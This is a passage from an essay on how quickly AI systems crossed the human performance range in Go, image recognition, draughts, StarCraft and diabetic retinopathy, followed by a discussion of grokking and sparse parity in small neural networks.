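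A further reply defended Yudkowsky's picture of the human brain, in which small differences could separate an idiot from a genius, while accepting that AI had not behaved as he expected. It argued that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous amount of knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve standard problems. On this view, extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does, so a system that advances mainly by learning more will move through the human range slowly. The argument was tentative, because intelligence might simply be knowledge of how to solve problems, in which case one could not substitute for the other.

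A person improves much more from playing a thousand games of chess or Go than an AI does from training on a thousand, which suggests that the person has some ability that the AI makes up for with more practice. A critic answered that developers have had little reason to make game-playing systems learn from few games, because a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. By the critic's very rough estimate, the networks in those systems are also about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are ten to a hundred times smaller than a human brain. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so the person's advantage may come partly from having a bigger brain.

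## Go: decades at amateur level, then a quick rise past the best players

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a reasonable Go program would be even harder to write than a reasonable chess program, because good play in Go depends more on judgment. In 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the best Go program still needed an eleven-stone head start to beat trainees in their early teens.

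### Ranks and handicap stones

Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 6 or 7 dan for strong amateurs. Professionals have their own dan grades, from one to nine. The weaker player in a game can take handicap stones, which are free moves at the start, and one amateur rank is worth about one stone. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a professional grade as a third of a stone and places a 9-dan professional at 9 dan on the amateur scale. On that scale, the human range covers 38 ranks.

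Ranks also convert roughly into Elo points. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) equates one amateur rank on KGS, an online Go server, with about 230 points, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 79%.

### Slow gains from 1968 to 2006

Albert Zobrist probably wrote the first Go program, in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the program could barely beat a beginner. A program from 1971 lost to a novice. Jon Diamond had written another by 1973, which played at about 20 to 25 kyu.

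Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, says only that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and counts more than 30 years from then until superhuman play in 2017. Her evidence for the early period is informed guesses from the programmer David Fotland and a Go wiki. If the British Go Association is right, the crossing took 44 to 49 years, about as long as in chess. Go would then also have had almost no slow start, because the first working programs were already near the bottom of the human range.

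Better evidence begins around 1990, when the Ing Foundation of Taiwan was offering prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, most of them teenagers of about 6 dan. According to the results on computer-go.info, Goliath won with a 17-stone handicap in 1991. HandTalk won with 13 stones in 1995, against two ten-year-olds and a nine-year-old, and with 11 stones in 1997, but no program ever won with nine. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) puts the pace of improvement at a little under one stone a year, with jumps and pauses.

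| Year | Result | Approximate rank of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Diamond's program beats a beginner | 20–25 kyu |
| 1991 | Goliath beats three young 5-dans with 17 stones | 13 kyu |
| 1997 | HandTalk beats two of three trainees with 11 stones | 6 kyu |
| 2008 | MoGo beats an 8-dan professional with 9 stones | 1 kyu |
| 2012 | Zen beats a 9-dan professional with 4 stones | 5–6 dan |
| 2015 | AlphaGo beats a 2-dan professional in even games | at least 7 dan |
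| 2016 | AlphaGo beats a 9-dan professional in even games | at least 9 dan |

Several of these ranks rest on one or two games. MoGo's opponent, for instance, thought it played at 2 or 3 dan, well above the 1 kyu that the handicap implies. The ranks also assume an opponent who did not know the program well. In 1998 Martin Müller, a 5-dan amateur, gave the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and still won, which would put it at about 25 kyu, no better than Diamond's program 25 years earlier. According to computer-go.info, someone who plays the same program repeatedly can learn to exploit its weaknesses and may improve by nine stones or more against it.

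### How Monte Carlo tree search restarted progress

Faster computers improved chess programs by letting them search deeper. This helps less in Go, where a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Even with the best possible pruning, which reduces 250 to about 16, doubling a computer's speed adds 0.25 half-moves of depth (ln 2/ln 16), compared with 0.4 in chess.

Evaluating positions was a bigger problem. Go has no simple equivalent of counting the pieces in chess, because whether a group of stones will survive can depend on fights that have not yet started. A program that searches deeper but misjudges the positions it reaches gains little. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly helped Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

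In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári published a method now known as Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it to the end and averages the results. It records how often each move led to a win, and in later games it favours moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Programmers don't have to describe what a good position looks like, and a larger computer can play more games.

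Programs then improved faster. By the estimates in the table, they gained about five ranks in the eleven years to 2008 and about five more in the next four. Zen's rating on KGS rose by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports gains of around 100 Elo points per doubling of computation, shrinking as total computation grows. At that rate, gaining one rank takes more than two doublings, or over four years if processors double in speed every two years. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better programs and larger machines rather than faster processors. MoGo's win in 2008 used a supercomputer with 800 nodes, although Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with an eight-stone handicap the same year on an eight-core PC.

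Go programs plateaued again from 2012 to early 2015. In March 2012, the program Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with a four-stone head start. Three years later, the program DolBaram beat Chikun Cho, also 9 dan, with the same head start, but Crazy Stone lost to him with three stones.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo. It kept Monte Carlo tree search but guided it with neural networks, whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on examples. Silver and colleagues describe how DeepMind first trained a "policy network" to predict the next move in 30 million positions from games on KGS. Its predictions were right 57% of the time, so the search could concentrate on a few plausible moves.

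DeepMind then let a copy of this network play against its own earlier versions and adjusted it to make winning moves more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program of 2-dan strength. The best earlier network trained only to imitate human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

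A second network, the value network, learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When trained on human games, it memorised the outcomes, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result. DeepMind fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking a single position from each. In its search, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, which worked better than using either alone.

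AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Running on one machine, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone received four handicap stones. A larger version running on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of games. At 230 rating points per rank, the larger version was about five ranks ahead of Crazy Stone.

In October 2015 the large version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, by five games to none, although Fan won two of five faster, informal games. Toby Manning, the referee, had lost to AlphaGo by about 17 points beforehand. In Diamond's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016), Manning recalls doubting that it had professional strength. The Korean professional Hajin Lee studied the games and doubted that AlphaGo could beat the best players. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee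 Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, then beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none in May.

### Was it a leap from children's level to champion level?

Go programs rose quickly to the top from about 6 dan, a level 35 ranks above a beginner and only three below the best professionals. In 2014 and 2015, 6-dan amateurs were still winning some even matches against the best programs and losing others. A popular version of this story has programs losing to children one year and beating the world champion soon afterwards, but the children on record were Ing Foundation trainees who played at about 6 dan.

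Go programs improved gradually between 1973 and 2012, rising by 25 to 30 ranks, or about two-thirds of a rank a year. Measured in handicap stones, they had crossed roughly nine-tenths of the human range before AlphaGo existed.

People disagree about whether Go programs surpassed the best players earlier than expected. DeepMind's 2016 paper said that a win over a professional had been thought at least a decade away. But Brundage found no rigorous survey behind that claim in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), and pointed out that Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years.

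The disagreement partly depends on the scale. If Zen was at 5 to 6 dan in 2012 and programs gained one rank a year, they would have reached 9 dan around the end of 2015, just before the match with Lee Sedol. The gap looks much larger in Elo ratings. A chart in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) puts Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee at 3,739. At 230 points a rank and one rank a year, that difference is eight years of progress. Handicap games may overstate the strength of the earlier programs, since the British Go Association notes that it is unclear how seriously professionals took these exhibitions. Ratings from games between related programs can instead make the gap look too large.

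AlphaGo also had far more resources than its predecessors. Brundage counts 15 to 20 people on the project, while most Go programs were written by one or two people or a university team. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. Its largest version, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, was rated more than 800 Elo points above the smallest. The blogger srconstantin therefore doubts that neural networks broke the trend in Go, and sees them mainly as a way to turn more computation into better play.

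Zen's results in 2016 are evidence against explaining the rise by hardware alone. Zen had reportedly added neural networks by January 2016. In March it beat a 9-dan professional with a three-stone handicap, and later that year it won one of three games against Cho without a handicap, running on a single machine with 44 processor cores and four graphics processors. A gain of about three stones in less than a year, on modest hardware, suggests that the neural networks contributed a lot.

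Progress departed most clearly from the earlier trend around and above the level of the best humans. AlphaGo's rating rose from 3,144 for the version that played Fan to 4,858 for Master, about 15 months later. If a rank is still worth 230 points at that level, AlphaGo improved roughly six times as fast as the earlier pace of one rank a year.

### AlphaGo Zero's training curve

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, tracks a single system, AlphaGo Zero, rather than the frontier. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned Go with the rules but no human games.

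AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the winner, v. The program plays against itself in a loop:

1. At each turn, it runs 1,600 search simulations, guided by p and v. The search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p because they take account of what happens later.
2. It picks a move using π and continues until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
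3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which then produces better targets.

The quantity that training minimises is

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The last term penalises large values of the network's adjustable numbers, θ.

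Self-play helps explain why AlphaGo Zero did not get stuck at the start. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so even when both sides played randomly, one side won and the program could learn from the result. A language model that fails every attempt at a problem has no success to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly over its three-day training run. After three hours, it played greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive and balancing influence against territory. Within 24 hours it was beating a network of the same design that had been trained on human games and was stronger at first. After 36 hours it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. At 72 hours it played that version under the conditions used in the match against Lee and won 100–0.

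A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185. That version beat Master 89 games to 11. Without search, the same network was rated only 3,055. DeepMind also found that using a newer type of network architecture and merging the policy and value networks each added about 600 points to AlphaGo's rating.

### AlphaZero and the order in which concepts appear

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero began learning each game with random play and overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training. It passed Elmo, the champion shogi program, in under two hours.

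An AI's rating can rise smoothly even when its individual skills appear at different times. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues tested whether they could reconstruct human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. They repeated the test for every layer and at many points in training, which showed when information about a concept, such as king safety, became available. They recovered many concepts, though often incompletely, and the concepts developed in much the same way across training runs.

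Finding a concept inside the network does not prove that the program can use it, so *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) also tested AlphaZero on positions in the board game Hex that it could win only by applying a given concept. Results on these tests improved about halfway through training. The network held partial information about one important pattern, the bridge, earlier in training, but AlphaZero could not use it until about 60% of the way through. AlphaZero also passed the tests using search before its network could choose the right moves unaided.

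Programs can learn Go concepts in a different order than people do. Go beginners learn early about ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. Programs can also learn things that people don't know. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's chess games that are absent from human games. Four leading grandmasters studied example positions as a test of whether people could learn the new concepts.

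### Why hours of training can follow decades of research

AlphaGo Zero took about 33 hours to go from beginner level to better than the program that beat Lee Sedol. The field took at least 44 years to cover a similar range, more than ten thousand times as long.

But hours are a poor measure of how much a system has learned. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about twelve years of continuous play, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running many games at once. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, and overtook the same version of AlphaGo in eight hours, compared with 36 for AlphaGo Zero. Both systems needed about 700 million training positions to get there, if AlphaGo Zero trained at an even rate, so the extra hardware shortened the training time but did not make the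 system improve more per position.

The training time also leaves out earlier work. By 2017, DeepMind had Monte Carlo tree search, a type of network developed for image recognition, and experience from building several earlier versions of AlphaGo. It had tuned the search settings in a preliminary run. Self-play was already an old idea. NeuroGo, a program from 1996, learned from games against itself but reached only a weak amateur level. Researchers spent decades finding a method that worked and waiting for computers that could run it.

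The frontier curve also shows a new system only at the level it reaches by the end of training. AlphaGo Zero climbed thousands of points during training, but it raised the Go record by only 327, from Master's 4,858 to 5,185. Chess is an even better example. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, used the steady rise of chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing does not necessarily bring exponential growth in performance, and some readers replied that AlphaZero invalidated the argument. In its 100-game match with Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, which chess programs had usually gained in a little over two years. Frequent draws may make the lead look smaller than it was.

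A fast training run still shows that progress need not slow at human level once a method works. The method can also carry over to new tasks, so that a field passes human level on a second task in far less time than on the first. AlphaZero needed no redesign for shogi, where conventional programs had only recently beaten human champions. This depends on exact rules, a clear winner and the ability to play millions of games easily, which many other tasks lack.

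Brundage also suggests that jumps could get larger, because the human range may be fairly narrow compared with what a good method can gain from more computation. Hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. If DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, with much faster computers, its first version might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman level.

### Beating superhuman programs with unusual play

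Grace dates superhuman Go to 2017 partly by combining results from different matches. Ke Jie lost three games to Master, too few to show which was better. But AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89% of games, so an Elo calculation implies that it would beat Ke more than half the time if Master would win at least 11% of its games against him. This assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent would do at least as well as that opponent against everyone else.

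Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to exploit KataGo, one of the best Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They win by leading KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders, not by playing good Go. The same tactic worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts also learned to use it without a computer's help and won consistently. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

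In Go, "superhuman" describes results against people who play normally. Müller's 1998 win, in which he gave the program a 29-stone handicap, exposed a similar problem in much weaker programs, and more than twenty years of progress did not remove it.

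## Image recognition: three years from untrained to trained human accuracy

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that image recognition programs took more than 14 years to match a person who had not practised the test, but only three more to match one who had. By contrast, the first chess and Go programs were already about as good as a human beginner, and their successors took decades to match the best players.

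The test comes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories, which computer scientists presented in 2009. From 2010 to 2017, research teams competed each year on a subset with 1,000 categories. They trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the organisers scored the programs on 100,000 others whose labels they kept secret. Each photograph has one official label but may show several objects, so a program could guess five categories. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the official label. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

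The best program of 2010 used visual features designed by hand and had an error of 28.2%. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features from the photographs, won with 15.3%. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists 16.4%, which is AlexNet's score without extra training data.) The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 with Google's GoogLeNet, 3.57% in 2015 with Microsoft's ResNet and 2.25% in 2017 with SENet, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. AI Impacts gives 4.5% for 2015, which is the error of a single ResNet network on a different set of photographs, whereas the winning entry combined several networks.

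### One trained person and five untrained ones

People find the test hard because they have to choose from 1,000 categories, many of them unfamiliar. Andrej Karpathy, in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014), describes a web page he built that showed each photograph beside the full list, with 13 example pictures per category. His colleagues at Stanford struggled with it. Even when he used GoogLeNet's guesses to shorten the list to about 100 categories, people had error rates as high as 13 to 15%. Karpathy then practised on 500 photographs and labelled 1,500 from the test, at about one a minute. His error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. A colleague with less practice labelled 280 and got about 12% wrong.

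Karpathy's 5.1% error rate became the standard figure for human accuracy, although it measures only one person. Because he was tested on 1,500 photographs, even his own error rate is known only to within about one percentage point either way. ResNet's error rate of 3.57% is clearly better than his, but a rate of 4.5% might not be.

To measure untrained performance, AI Impacts had five people, its researchers and a few friends, take the test on a public version of Karpathy's web page with no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% of the photographs right, and AI Impacts used the median, 81%, as beginner level. It points out that hardly anyone classifies ImageNet photographs as a hobby, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after long practice.

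Trained and untrained people differ on this test mostly in how well they know the categories, not in how well they see. Karpathy spent some days learning the categories, but he still put 24% of his errors down to not realising that the right one was on the list. Another 37% came from confusing similar animals, including some of the more than 120 breeds of dog. None came from failing to recognise a small or thin object, which caused 21% of GoogLeNet's errors.

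### How the crossing time depends on the baselines

If the human range starts at the median of the five, AI entered it in 2012. The worst of the five had an error of 26%, and the 2010 winner was already close to that. AlexNet did not reach the best person's 11%, and it narrowly missed the 13 to 15% of Karpathy's colleagues. If one of these better results marks the untrained level, AI entered the range in 2013 or 2014 and crossed it in one or two years, since Karpathy wrote in February 2015 that several systems had already beaten his 5.1%.

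The rise from untrained to trained human accuracy takes longer if trained accuracy is set at a stricter level. Karpathy wrote that "human accuracy is not a point", because people make fewer errors with more effort and expertise. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get the error down to 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit. The winning programs' error fell below 3% between 2015 and 2017, so using 3% as the trained level would make the rise up to five years long.

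Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, put the date later still. They spent much of a year working out which categories each photograph shows, so that naming a second object in the picture would not count as a mistake. They then compared models with five people trained for the task. No model matched the best of the five until 2020, so by this standard reaching human accuracy overall took eight years. On the 590 categories that are objects, that year's best model was still 4% behind people, and at least 10% behind on a newly collected set of photographs.

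The figure of 14 years before the human range is even less certain. AI Impacts counts from LeNet, a 1998 image-recognition network, and says "over" 14 years because it doesn't know when the first working system appeared. Programs reached the untrained human level two years after the first ImageNet contest, where they already got 72% of photographs right, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

The length of the slow start also depends on treating an untrained adult as a beginner. An adult who has never seen the ImageNet categories still has decades of practice at recognising things. A toddler who can name a few dozen objects is more like someone who has just learned the rules of chess. If we set the bottom of the human range at the toddler's level, some of the 14 years would count as part of the crossing instead of the slow start.

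### Measuring progress by the errors that remain

In *performance trends in ai* (2017), srconstantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing as programs approached and passed human accuracy. Readers objected that gains in percentage points always shrink as accuracy nears 100%. She then replotted the results as the negative logarithm of the error rate, −ln(error), so that each halving of the error rate counts as the same amount of progress. When the error rate is low, this is almost the same as the log-odds of a right answer.

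The winning scores give the following average gains per year.

| Period | Accuracy, points per year | −ln(error), per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 6.5 | 0.31 |
| 2012–2014 | 4.3 | 0.41 |
| 2014–2015 | 3.1 | 0.63 |
| 2015–2017 | 0.7 | 0.23 |

Between 2010 and 2015, the yearly gain in accuracy halved, while the gain in −ln(error) doubled. Progress in −ln(error) did not visibly slow at Karpathy's level. Over the seven years, the error halved about every two years. srconstantin describes the ImageNet line as roughly straight, with a jump in 2012 when deep neural networks arrived.

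On this scale, the three-year crossing also looks unremarkable. The untrained level, an error of 19%, is at 1.66 and Karpathy's level is at 2.98, a distance of 1.32. Programs gained an average of 0.41 a year from 2010 to 2015, so at a constant pace they would have covered that distance in just over three years. They crossed the human range quickly because it was narrow compared with their usual progress.

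Error rates do not always fall in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On MNIST, an older test of reading handwritten digits, programs roughly halved their error in the five years after 1998 and then took about 15 years to halve it again. The ImageNet line also flattens after 2015, perhaps partly because wrong labels keep the error from falling to zero.

### Label errors above human level

Karpathy found wrong labels on only about 5 of his 1,500 photographs. Later researchers checked more strictly and found many more. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators checked all 50,000 photographs in the public validation set and rewrote unclear category definitions as they went. The paper reports that about 12% of the official labels are wrong, that a third of the photographs show objects from several categories, and that 3.8% show nothing from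 any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, an American snake that a non-expert could hardly tell from the viper.

With five guesses, a program can often include a doubtful official label along with the right one, which is how SENet's error could be only 2.25%. But most papers now report top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess. By Volkov and colleagues' figures, the official label matches nothing the annotators marked in 8.6% of the photographs that have a valid category. A program that always named something the annotators had marked could therefore score at most 91.4% against the official labels. EVA-02, the best model in their comparison, scores 91.3%.

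EVA-02's scores on the different groups of photographs imply that it repeated the official label in at least a third of the cases where that label is wrong. It was trained on labels collected in much the same way, and apparently learned some of their mistakes. Correcting the official labels raises its accuracy by only 0.05 points, while GPT-5.4, a general model that relies less on such labels, gains 5.1 points and reaches 77.6%. Near the ceiling, a higher score can therefore mean either better recognition or closer imitation of the people who made the labels.

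*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new judgments from five raters per task and found that recent models had improved much less on the resulting labels than on the official ones. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that non-expert annotators, on average, could not tell the best models' predictions from the official labels.

The photographs that programs still get wrong are a poor guide to what programs cannot recognize. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the photographs that 66 models all missed. Of those that annotators could decide on, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a right label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no model could name. Better labels may not settle the matter, because two separate efforts to relabel the validation set agree on whether the official label is right for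 only 86% of photographs. This 14% disagreement is far larger than the gap between the leading models, so ImageNet can show that programs have passed Karpathy, but hardly by how much.

### Draughts, StarCraft and diabetic retinopathy

AI Impacts made similar counts for other tasks, with baselines at least as improvised as those for ImageNet.

| Task | Start of the count | End of the count | Years |
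|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | About 1956: a program shown on television, said to beat novices | 1994: six draws with the world champion | About 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998: bot writers' impression that a bot could beat a new player | 2018: 5–0 against one strong professional | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: first known program, slightly below the average of 14 eye doctors | 2016: on a par with eight eye doctors | "Around ten", but 20 by these dates |
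| ImageNet | 2012: median of five untrained people | 2015: one trained person | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the end of that crossing to a match in English draughts (checkers) between the program Chinook and the champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness, and Chinook became champion without ever having beaten him. Geller's *Checkmate for checkers* (2007) reported that a program had become unbeatable that year, after which programs could improve only by beating weaker players more reliably.

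StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts the time until DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship standings, which is a high professional level but not necessarily a superhuman one. A year later, AlphaStar was in the top 0.15% of players on the European servers, still behind the very best (Scientific American, *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*). Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it could give commands faster and more accurately than a person, and Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

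Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. Their accuracy is measured by sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they detect) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes they clear). *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) uses as a baseline doctors who average 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A 1996 program had 88% and 84%, so it found more of the disease but raised more false alarms. Google's 2016 program had 97.5% and 93.4%, still slightly below the doctors' average on specificity. Whether either program was better than a doctor depends on the doctor and on how one weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* describes a study in which an algorithm was significantly more accurate than general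 ophthalmologists but not clearly different from retina specialists.

### Are perception tasks faster than games?

The three years on ImageNet, compared with 20 to about 50 for the games, are only weak evidence that AI learns to see faster than it learns to play. Image recognition took 17 years to get from LeNet in 1998 to the human mark in 2015, and research on it is older than LeNet. The main difference is that image programs spent most of those years below the level of untrained people, while early board-game programs could play like beginners just by looking a few moves ahead. Nobody could write down rules for what makes a photograph show a dog, so image programs reached the human range only when they could learn from a million labelled examples on fast enough processors. The same method soon took them through the rest of that range.

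srconstantin suggested in 2017 that deep learning might be especially good at sensory tasks, because the networks that process images resemble the brain's sensory cortex. This was a guess, and it would help explain the jump in 2012.

A simpler explanation is practice. It accounts for much of the human range in chess but less of it here, since Karpathy trained on only 500 photographs. The retinopathy record fits this explanation better than it fits the idea that perception is easy. Detecting retinopathy is also a visual task, but the baseline is doctors with years of training, and programs that started just below them took 20 years to match them. The comparison is rough, because the programs were tested on different sets of images and no one measured how well an untrained person would do.

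## Small neural networks that stay at chance and then learn suddenly

The records for games and photographs combine many programs that different people built over decades. With a small neural network, researchers can repeat the same training run thousands of times, change one setting and inspect the network at any stage. In some of these experiments, the "slow, then fast" shape is extreme. The network does no better than guessing for most of its training, then quickly masters the task. These curves all show performance against the number of training steps. Each step slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does.

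### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their most extreme run used division on a clock with 97 numbers. They trained the network on half of the possible problems and tested it on the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Random guessing would get about 1% right.

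The network answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the test problems until step 100,000, and came close to a perfect score on them only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking.

The rise took several hundred thousand steps. It looks more sudden on a logarithmic time axis, where the distance from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is the same as from 100 to 1,000. On a linear axis, the stretch near chance level would fill only about the first tenth of the run.

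The researchers also chose settings that made the delay long. For this run they switched off weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, to emphasise how late the improvement can come. The amount of training data matters even more. On a task about combining permutations, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. On one of the more complicated operations, the network never did more than memorise its training data, even with 95% of the table.

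### What changes inside the network before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network adds numbers. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around to 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network's test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 passes through this data and then rose to nearly 100%.

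The trained network treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by combining rotations. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113.

The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. A single wave also gives high scores to some wrong answers, so the network adds up waves of five frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. Removing these five frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance level, while removing all the others instead improved it slightly.

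They could then measure how far this method had developed at earlier stages of training. For one measure, they kept only the five frequencies and tested how well the network predicted. For the other, they removed those frequencies and tested how well it still did on the training problems.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training problems and made no use of the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing those frequencies hurt performance more and more, so the network was increasingly using the general method even on problems it had memorised. Meanwhile, its ordinary training and test results hardly changed. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test performance jumped. The general method had largely formed before the jump, but the remaining memorised answers presumably interfered with it on new problems. Weight decay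 favoured the general method because that method solves the task with smaller weights.

Researchers could not have used these measures as a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before they could apply their measures, and even then they could not predict when the jump would come.

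Weight decay also cannot be the whole explanation. The network in Power's most extreme run generalised without it, although Nanda's networks never did so without weight decay or a similar constraint. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed a broader cause, the overall size of the weights. Almost any large weights give low training error, but only weights in a middle range of sizes give low test error. A network that starts with weights above that range can therefore memorise quickly but take a long time to drift into it. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-style tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) even found grokking in linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a straight line.

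When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared. Both still improved sharply after a delay, which memorisation cannot explain.

### Sparse parity: a plateau on fresh examples

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a problem called sparse parity. Each example is a row of n values, each either +1 or −1. The right answer is the product of k of these values, always in the same positions, and the network has to learn which positions they are. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. The networks received new random examples at every step, so memorising examples would not have helped.

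A network that has found only part of the correct set is no more accurate than guessing. Suppose it has found two of the three positions but has the third wrong. Its answer then equals the correct answer multiplied by two unrelated random values, so it is right exactly half the time.

Nearly all the networks stayed close to 50% accuracy for a long time and then improved rapidly to 100%. They probably weren't searching at random for the right positions, because a random search sometimes succeeds early, and none of the networks did in a million runs. The time a network took also depended mostly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it got.

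Barak and colleagues instead found a small signal that accumulates during training. Training changes each weight according to how much that change would reduce the error. At the start, these changes are slightly larger for the weights on the relevant positions than for the others. In the case they analysed, the difference is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), or about 1/50 for n = 50 and k = 3, ignoring constant factors. Random variation hides this difference in any single example, but the difference adds up over many steps. The largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value grows throughout the plateau, even though accuracy does not improve.

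They proved that if k is at least 3, the share of training time that an idealised network spends on the plateau, with an error of 49% or more, approaches 100% as n grows.

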